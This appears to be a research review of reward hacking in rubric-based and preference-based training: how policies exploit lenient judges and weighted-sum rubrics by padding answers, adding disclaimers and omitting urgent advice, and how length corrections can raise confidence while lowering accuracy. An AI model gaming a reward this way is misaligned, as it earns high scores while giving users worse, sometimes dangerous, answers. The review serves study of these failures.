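Suppose someone writes that their carbon monoxide alarm is going off and they have a headache. A short answer tells them to leave the building immediately, call emergency services from outside and see a doctor. A long answer explains how to test the alarm, lists symptoms and common sources of the gas under neat headings, and recommends seeing a doctor at the end, but never tells them to leave.

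| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to leave the building immediately | 10 | Yes | No |
| Names three symptoms of poisoning | 5 | No | Yes |
| Names three common sources of the gas | 5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends seeing a doctor | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to test the alarm | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses headings or a list | 2 | No | Yes |
| Points out of 30 | | 14 | 20 |

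The long answer gets a reward of 0.67 and the short one 0.47, although the judge made no mistakes. The criterion that matters most has the largest weight, but the other criteria together have twice its weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study centered on medical rubrics, calls this compensation. It argues that training will tend to produce such answers because an easy criterion can be worth as many points as a hard one. A reminder to drink water may score the same as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and a model can include the reminder every time.

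The researchers checked this incentive before training anything. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test raised it by 0.3. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of the deletion and the risky test are no larger than noise.

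### Judges that give credit too easily

Real judges also make mistakes, and training can exploit those mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection generated by language models.

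The researchers ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

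The false credits fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. All three types of error favor vague answers like those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

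The policy trained against the weak judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. The policy trained against the stronger judge kept almost all of its gain.

A developer could stop training at the peak, but finding it with a panel is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need one. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more, and its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. They also found that the untrained model could already meet most of the medical criteria when it could read them. Its answers earned 75% of the points by the panel's count with the rubric and 25%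 without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make judges harder to exploit by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored every answer to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to seem well organized, then raises the reward only some of the time.

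GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored the answers on other test questions. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and its answers to science questions all reached the length limit.

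Removing half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end of training, compared with 21.5 points with all the criteria. A developer who could identify the peak would do better to stop training there, since the science score with all the criteria peaked at 67.5%.

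Dropout also can't correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Dropping each criterion with probability f multiplies its expected contribution by 1 − f, so the criteria keep the same relative importance on average. The stronger judge also only checked whether answers met a rubric, so the experiment provides little evidence about qualities that the rubric leaves out.

### Points for including things

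To see what rubrics reward, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. The table shows the main categories, with the share of points that answers earned before and after training with the stronger judge.

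| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Earned before | Earned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A disclaimer or referral | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of a particular fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correct content | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

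The largest gain was for disclaimers and referrals. One such criterion requires that the response "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action," which a policy can meet by ending every answer with the same sentence. Arena voters gave answers no credit for caveats, but a rubric with this item rewards them. The extra disclaimers did not make the answers seem safer. When the panel rated answers without seeing the rubric, its average safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61 on a seven-point scale.

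During the same training run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see whether longer answers met more criteria of particular kinds, the researchers followed 500 prompts through eight stages of training and compared each answer with the average for its own prompt. Longer answers met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was uncorrelated with meeting the other criteria (−0.005). This is consistent with the policy learning to write more in order to include more. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Anything else that changed steadily during training would also have correlated with length, and they didn't train a policy on a rubric with a different balance of criteria for comparison.

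The growth in length may also explain part of a drop in accuracy. The panel's average rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, but the scale counted errors, so three or four false claims earned a lower score than one or two. An answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate would therefore score lower. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more false claims (0.20) but not a higher share of them (−0.01). A patient would still have to work out which of the extra claims are wrong.

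### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. When panel members could see the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they couldn't, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (Counting individual verdicts and leaving out ties, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%.) Without the rubric, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but worse on every other quality. Conciseness fell furthest, from 5.71 to 2.80.

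However, the comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral about length, because its instructions listed conciseness as one of five qualities to rate. They also told the judges to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) later showed how much such instructions matter. One of the models they trained, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat its untrained version in 20.7% of comparisons under these instructions and in 88.6% under different ones. They didn't try the second set on a model trained with an ordinary rubric reward, so nobody knows whether the 78.4% would hold under it.

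Different judges can also reach opposite conclusions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models that weren't shown a rubric compared answers from before and after rubric training. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the earlier answers in 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna didn't.

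The stronger evidence in this study comes from specific criteria written by physicians. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, then scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria that were not used in training. Coverage is the share of points earned on detailed criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

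Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Average length grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy or unclear that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Physicians wrote the criteria, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers against them and also scored coverage. On a set of answers that physicians had also graded, it agreed with their verdicts slightly less than the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), and it did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be. Appropriateness also fell when other models judged the answers, but the size of the drop depended on the judge. It fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna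 as the judge, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with a model from the same family as the training judge.

The decline was smaller outside medicine. On a set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in ordinary dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing tasks. The paper does not explain the improvement in writing.

### Missing criteria or faulty addition?

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the contents of the rubrics. A rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer might be bloated, misleading or off the point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead blames the weighted sum, and tests this by changing one part of the training at a time. In the "grouped" version, the researchers sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups without rewording them. An answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion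 in the group.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
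| Judge reads all criteria and gives one score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| One criterion for appropriateness added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered almost a third of the 28-point loss, although the answers remained very long. The researchers conclude that the loss occurs through long answers, but length isn't its cause.

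The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test didn't cover answers of 3,000 or 4,000 characters. Among the medical models whose answer lengths the paper reports, every one that averaged under 5,000 characters scored above 41 for appropriateness, and only one of the others did. Most of the models with short answers had also learned little from the rubric, so this pattern doesn't establish that brevity helped. But very long answers may still be inappropriate partly because they are long, and cutting them from 11,700 to 6,800 characters may not have been enough.

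According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, OpenAI's 2026 evaluations penalize longer answers on HealthBench, both in the system card for GPT-5.5 and in HealthBench Professional, a newer test built from clinicians' own chats. This penalty makes it harder to raise a published score by writing more, but like Arena's style correction, it doesn't change the training signal. It could also make a model look better than it is, as with the one with the halved limit, whose answers were shorter but no more appropriate.

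Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, although in the carbon monoxide example it would have put the short answer ahead, with 34 of 50 points to the long answer's 20. In a real rubric with around 30 criteria, the easy criteria may still add up to more points than the critical ones.

The table also offers some support for the other explanation. Adding a single criterion, which required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points, compared with 8.9 for grouping. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what the physician criteria measure. That is a fair reason to discount it as a repair, but the gain from adding it is also what one would expect if the original rubrics had left out something important.

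Ryu and colleagues had less success with extra criteria. They added two general ones to each medical rubric, requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The trained model beat the untrained one in 4.3% of comparisons, barely more than the 3.1% without the added criteria. Giving more weight to criteria about what to leave out raised the figure only to 8.5%. A general criterion may have little influence when it is one of about 30 that are added together. The criterion that worked in the other study carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight.

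The two explanations are therefore compatible. A weighted sum rewards answers for meeting easy criteria, and a rubric that consists mostly of things to include has many easy criteria.

### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a fix called ProRubric, which takes grouping further. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, which in medicine might cover ruling out emergencies, recommending tests and deciding what the patient should do next. The model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the answer earns nothing for that group, whatever else it contains. The judge gives one verdict per group, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

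This changes what a single criterion is worth. If the policy meets the criteria in a group independently of one another, a small increase in the probability of meeting criterion i raises the expected reward in proportion to

(weight of the group) × (probability of meeting all the other criteria in the group)

Suppose a group has five criteria and the policy is learning to meet the fifth. If it meets each of the other four half the time, the second factor is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so learning the fifth adds very little reward. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the factor is 0.66. The policy therefore gains much more reward from completing a nearly finished group than from meeting an isolated easy criterion.

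In the carbon monoxide example, the instruction to leave and the referral to a doctor might form one group worth 14 points, and the other four criteria a second group worth 16. The long answer then loses its points for the referral, but it still scores higher, 16 to 14, because the group scores are added together. A failure clause that gives no points for the second group when an answer delays evacuation would reduce the long answer's score to zero.

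Much depends on how well the generating model writes these clauses. The paper prints a rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It assigns 59 points for recognizing the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that never recommended urgent care could still earn the points for causes and tests, about two-thirds of the total. Several failure clauses also require more content. One fails answers that don't mention CT scans of both regions, and another fails answers that don't explain how pain in one region can come from the other.

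With ProRubric, appropriateness was 36.8, up from 26.0 with the ordinary sum, and coverage rose to 35.0. For an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the ordinary sum. Both models still scored well below their untrained versions, which had appropriateness scores of 54.1 and 62.5. The smaller model's ProRubric answers still averaged 9,800 characters because covering another group still earned more reward.

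Requiring every criterion in a group to hold doesn't seem essential. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well (36.3), and so did having the judge read the whole original checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 (36.7). In medicine, a developer could therefore get most of the benefit without grouping. In science, the single score recovered much less than ProRubric did.

Combining repairs worked better than any single repair. ProRubric with the added appropriateness criterion reached 43.1 for appropriateness, recovering about three-fifths of the loss. ProRubric with a moderate KL penalty (β = 0.01) scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, with answers of 4,900 characters. That policy learned less of the rubric but lost only 6 points of appropriateness, which may be the best compromise in the study.

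### Penalizing unnecessary sentences

Ryu and colleagues address length more directly. They describe an ordinary rubric reward as measuring recall, or how much of the desired content an answer includes. Their method, FORK, adds a measure of precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, an LLM judge matches them to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one credit, which its matching sentences share equally. If four sentences all advise seeing a doctor, each gets only a quarter of the credit for that criterion. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit from all the criteria reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. The reward then combines the two measures:

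reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

This β sets how much recall counts relative to precision and is unrelated to the KL penalty. At β = 1, the formula gives the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. A longer answer with 60% recall and 30% precision scores 0.40, while a shorter one with 50% recall and 60% precision scores 0.55.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the results. Wins are against the untrained model.

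| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the gain in recall with answers less than half as long. With β at 1.25, recall matched that of the ordinary reward (35.8%), and precision was still 49.0%. The share of wins on HealthBench rose from 7.1% to 74.1%. On RubricHub's science test questions, where the ordinary reward had done less damage, it rose from 38.6% to 61.5%.

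The wins were judged under the same instructions that emphasize conciseness and count false claims, so FORK trains for much of what this test measures. Its advantage over the untrained model held up under the alternative instructions, where it won 84.8% of the medical comparisons. But no people compared the answers. A simpler reward had a judge state an overall preference between the policy's answer and the untrained model's. The model trained with it won almost as often (65.4%) with answers of similar length, though its recall was only 27.5%.

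FORK also judges necessity by the rubric, so it counts a useful sentence as unnecessary if the sentence matches no criterion. It doesn't prevent compensation either. If every sentence in both carbon monoxide answers counted as necessary and correct, the long answer would score 0.80 and the short one 0.64, and training would still favor the long answer, which never tells the user to leave.

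## What happens when length is taken out of the reward?

Developers can also reduce the effect of length on the score without changing how answers are judged. This usually makes answers shorter. But length is correlated with other features of an answer, such as how confident it sounds, and these can change too when training stops rewarding length. In one experiment, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter, more confident and less accurate.

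### Correcting the score

The simplest correction is a penalty per token:

corrected score = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens in y)

If a reward model adds 0.002 for each token regardless of content, setting λ to 0.002 cancels the bonus. A larger penalty favors short answers for being short. But one value of λ may not suit all answers. The curve Zhao and colleagues fitted rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a penalty that is right for short answers will be too large for long ones.

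ODIN, which Lichang Chen and others introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two small output layers, called heads, that use the same internal representation of an answer. Both heads learn from the raters' choices, but training also makes one head's score follow length as closely as possible and the other's as little as possible. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other one, which is meant to measure quality.

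Both methods treat the relationship between length and score as a straight line. Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM to handle a curve. They train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. Finally, they train the reward model further to minimize

−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) ) + | correlation between r and the fitted curve |

The first term keeps the scores consistent with the raters' choices, and the second reduces their correlation with the curve. The method never subtracts the curve from the score. The reward model and the small network take turns training, eight steps at a time, so the curve continues to match whatever length preference remains.

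To compare the methods, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4 compared the picks with reference answers. GPT-4 may favor long answers itself, so they reported AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates, which correct the evaluation for length as a length correction does for the reward. The method fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the variables, then estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

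| Reward model | Agrees with people who chose the longer answer | Agrees with people who chose the shorter answer | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 |
| Penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 |

FiMi-RM scored the longer answer higher in about 57% of the test pairs, compared with 65% for the uncorrected model and 58% for people. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Using FiMi-RM with Gemma2-9B raised the length-controlled win rate from 62.9% to 66.7% and cut the average answer from 179 tokens to 123.

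Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation may be the wrong target, since people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer. Their method, like their curve, is also limited because it pools answers to different prompts.

### Training pairs that separate length from content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) changes the training data instead. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now scores B above the rewritten A, the original ranking probably depended on length.

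The researchers made several rewrites for each pair and flagged the pair if more than half of the comparisons reversed. They then trained the reward model on two kinds of examples from the flagged pairs. In the first, B beats the shortened A, so the two answers differ in content but not in length. In the second, A beats a same-length version of itself with worse content, for example because GPT-4o-mini removed details or substituted other information.

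The researchers flagged 47.4% of 49,861 pairs, but they had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the rate doesn't apply to preference data in general. The new labels may also be wrong, because the researchers discarded the original labels and relied on the scores of a small model, OpenLLaMA-3B, to decide that B should win. If A's content was better, that pair trained the reward model to prefer the worse content.

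A policy trained with the corrected reward model, and also based on OpenLLaMA-3B, had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained with the uncorrected reward model. Its answers were also almost half as long. The ordinary win rate rose much less, from 28.5% to 32.6%.

The corrected reward model was hardly better than chance at identifying good answers, with an average accuracy of 50.6% on RewardBench. On pairs in which Arena voters had chosen a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, so it had stopped favoring the longer answer but still couldn't predict which one people preferred.

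The version of ODIN that Kim and colleagues built scored almost the same on RewardBench (49.6%), but the policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of only 12.2%, down from 17.0% before reinforcement learning. RewardBench accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how the policy would perform after training. ODIN did well in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, but each group was testing it as a rival to its own method, with different models and data, so neither result settles how well ODIN works.

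### Shorter answers that sound more certain

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether a length penalty changes anything besides length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8. They ran the training with four random seeds at each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
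|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third measure is the probability that the model states more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence is uninformative. In TriviaQA, the model answers trivia questions in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes.

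Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, once longer answers no longer earn a higher reward, training reinforces another feature that the reward model scores highly. Confidence is a likely candidate because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and leaving out a hedge also shortens the answer.

But the experiment doesn't establish that explanation. Short answers may contain fewer hedges and less reasoning, in which case the penalty would make answers more confident and less accurate even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. Repeating the experiment with confidence also removed from the reward would help separate the two explanations, because the reward model's preference for confidence couldn't cause any rise that remained.

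The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, an answer 100 tokens longer than another has to score 8 points higher to earn the same reward. Taken literally, the Bradley-Terry formula says that raters would choose an answer with such a lead 99.97% of the time. (A reward model's leads can be larger than raters' choices justify, so the penalty may be less extreme than this suggests.)

The researchers also didn't match the penalty to the reward model's own length weight. Fein and colleagues had found almost no correlation between this reward model's scores and length among answers to the same prompt, so the penalty may have created a preference for short answers instead of removing a preference for long ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the risks of penalties of arbitrary size than of the risks of correcting a measured bias.

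Because the experiment used four seeds, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it may not hold for larger policies or other reward models. Sycophancy is one reason to be cautious about predicting such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues also analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). A length penalty might therefore be expected to make a model more sycophantic, but their measure of sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount in the GRPO experiment.

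### A two-feature example

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score for each standard deviation of length and 0.1 for each standard deviation of confidence. Among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, the two features are normally distributed and have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers tend to hedge more. With β at 0.1, the exact solution to the training objective gives these averages for the trained policy, in standard deviations from the reference policy's average:

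length = (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 1.5

confidence = (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 0

The reward model favors confidence, but training doesn't increase it, because the reward for length pushes the policy towards answers that hedge more. Removing the length term from the reward gives

length = (0 − 0.5 × 0.1) / 0.1 = −0.5

confidence = (0.1 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.1 = 1

The policy trained on the corrected reward gives answers that are two standard deviations shorter and one standard deviation more confident than those of the policy trained on the original reward. Yet the correction worked as intended, since the weight on length is now zero and the weight on confidence is still 0.1. It will therefore look completely successful on a test that measures these weights.

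The general formula for the side effect is

change in confidence = −(correlation with length × length weight removed) / β

The increase in confidence doesn't depend on the reward's weight on confidence. If that weight were zero, removing the length term would still raise confidence by one standard deviation, from −1 to 0. In this simple model, a correction for length can therefore shift another feature that isn't itself rewarded.

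Whether the correction improves the answers depends on how length relates to quality. Suppose quality depends only on accuracy, which is uncorrelated with confidence. The same formula, with accuracy in place of confidence, then gives four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
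| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.6 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +1 | +0.6 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +1 | −0.6 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model and correction, and only the reference policy differs. The correlations are calculated across that policy's answers. In the last two rows, longer answers tend to be more accurate, so a policy that stops writing them loses accuracy.

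### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a case in which four reference policies lead to these four outcomes, while the reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same. Every score calculated from the test set, including ranking accuracy and scores on benchmarks such as RewardBench, is therefore identical for all four policies. This would hold even if the developer knew the true quality of every test answer. Correcting several features at once doesn't solve the problem if the developer still checks the result on the same fixed answers.

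The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. A fixed test may still be useful when its answers resemble those of the policy being trained, because length, confidence and accuracy will then be correlated in similar ways. But there is also practical evidence of the problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Ivison and others in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

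Their second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, then comparing the two policies' answers on true quality and on every irrelevant feature that might have changed. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, and it is still hard to apply because developers have no direct measure of true quality. Accuracy on factual questions can stand in for part of it, as accuracy on TriviaQA did in the experiment.

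### What published corrections report

To see how this affects existing methods, Lamparth and colleagues retested two of them on five reward models. The first, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from a reward model's internal representation. The second, a calibration that Huang and others published in 2025, fits a curve to estimate the typical score of answers of similar length, then subtracts the estimated effect of length from each answer's score.

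On AlpacaEval, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models all tended to give higher scores to shorter answers after calibration. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than it had been before, in either direction. On grade-school math problems, all five models tended to give higher scores to longer answers after calibration.

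For example, one prompt might have answers of 50 and 100 words that both score 1. Another prompt needs more explanation and has answers of 300 and 350 words that both score 3. The score doesn't change with length within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four scores rises by about 0.0077 per word. Subtracting that line leaves the longer answer to each prompt about 0.38 below the shorter one.

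The retest then used the calibrated scores to select answers. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On the math problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of the declines were larger than sampling noise would explain. Fein and colleagues' method again helped four of the five reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these Lamparth's team found the decline in its own retests. Another 12 measured an improvement in the resulting policies' answers but didn't report enough about other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policies' answers got better or worse. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policies' answers.

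The survey shows that the field has rarely looked for substitution, not that it has occurred in 30 methods. Most of these works predate the standard, and the 12 with better policies have some evidence in their favor. To claim a successful repair, Lamparth and colleagues would require a developer to:

- use the corrected reward to select answers or train a policy, and report how quality changes
- measure other features in the resulting answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy
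- report the scale of the scores before and after the correction, since a change of scale has the same effect as a change in β
- repeat the test with at least two reference policies of different origins, using a version of the correction that compares answers to the same prompt

Even this would rule out substitution only among the features the developer measured. It also costs far more than running a benchmark, although best-of-n selection avoids the cost of training a new policy.

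Length-controlled win rates meet part of this standard because they are based on the policy's own answers, but they don't show what else has changed. If the judge favors confident wording, a policy can raise its win rate by hedging less, even if its answers are no more accurate.

### Does a correction that depends on the question avoid the problem?

The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues keeps some of the reward for length. Like ODIN, it gives the reward model a quality head and a length head. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

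reward = quality score + (weight for this prompt) × length score

The method learns from the raters' choices how much weight to give length for each prompt. The weight can be large for an open-ended request and small for a simple factual question.

The corrected reward model reduced the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.51 to −0.02 and predicted people's choices slightly better than the uncorrected model. The researchers then trained policies on the different rewards and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward.

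| Reward used in training | Average length | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 261 | – | – | – |
| Data with lengths balanced | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Before reinforcement learning, the average answer length was 198. Balancing the data made answers much shorter than this, and they lost to the uncorrected policy's answers more often than they won, which looks like overcorrection. This data-balancing baseline, not the adaptive method, is why the survey counts the paper among the five in which quality fell. The adaptive policy's answers were also shorter than the uncorrected policy's but beat them more often than they lost, so the judge wasn't simply choosing the longer answer.

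The adaptive method is a sensible response to overcorrection because it can keep the reward for length on questions where longer answers tend to be better. It should also reduce side effects on those questions. In the two-feature example, removing only half of the length weight would raise confidence by 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1. But where the method removes the whole length weight, the side effect would be as large as with a uniform correction. The quality head can also still reward confident wording, since training only discourages it from following length.

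Bu and colleagues don't report the trained policies' confidence or factual accuracy in their main results. GPT-4o's preferences can't substitute for those measurements, because a judge biased toward a confident tone could favor the adaptive policy's answers even if they had become less accurate.
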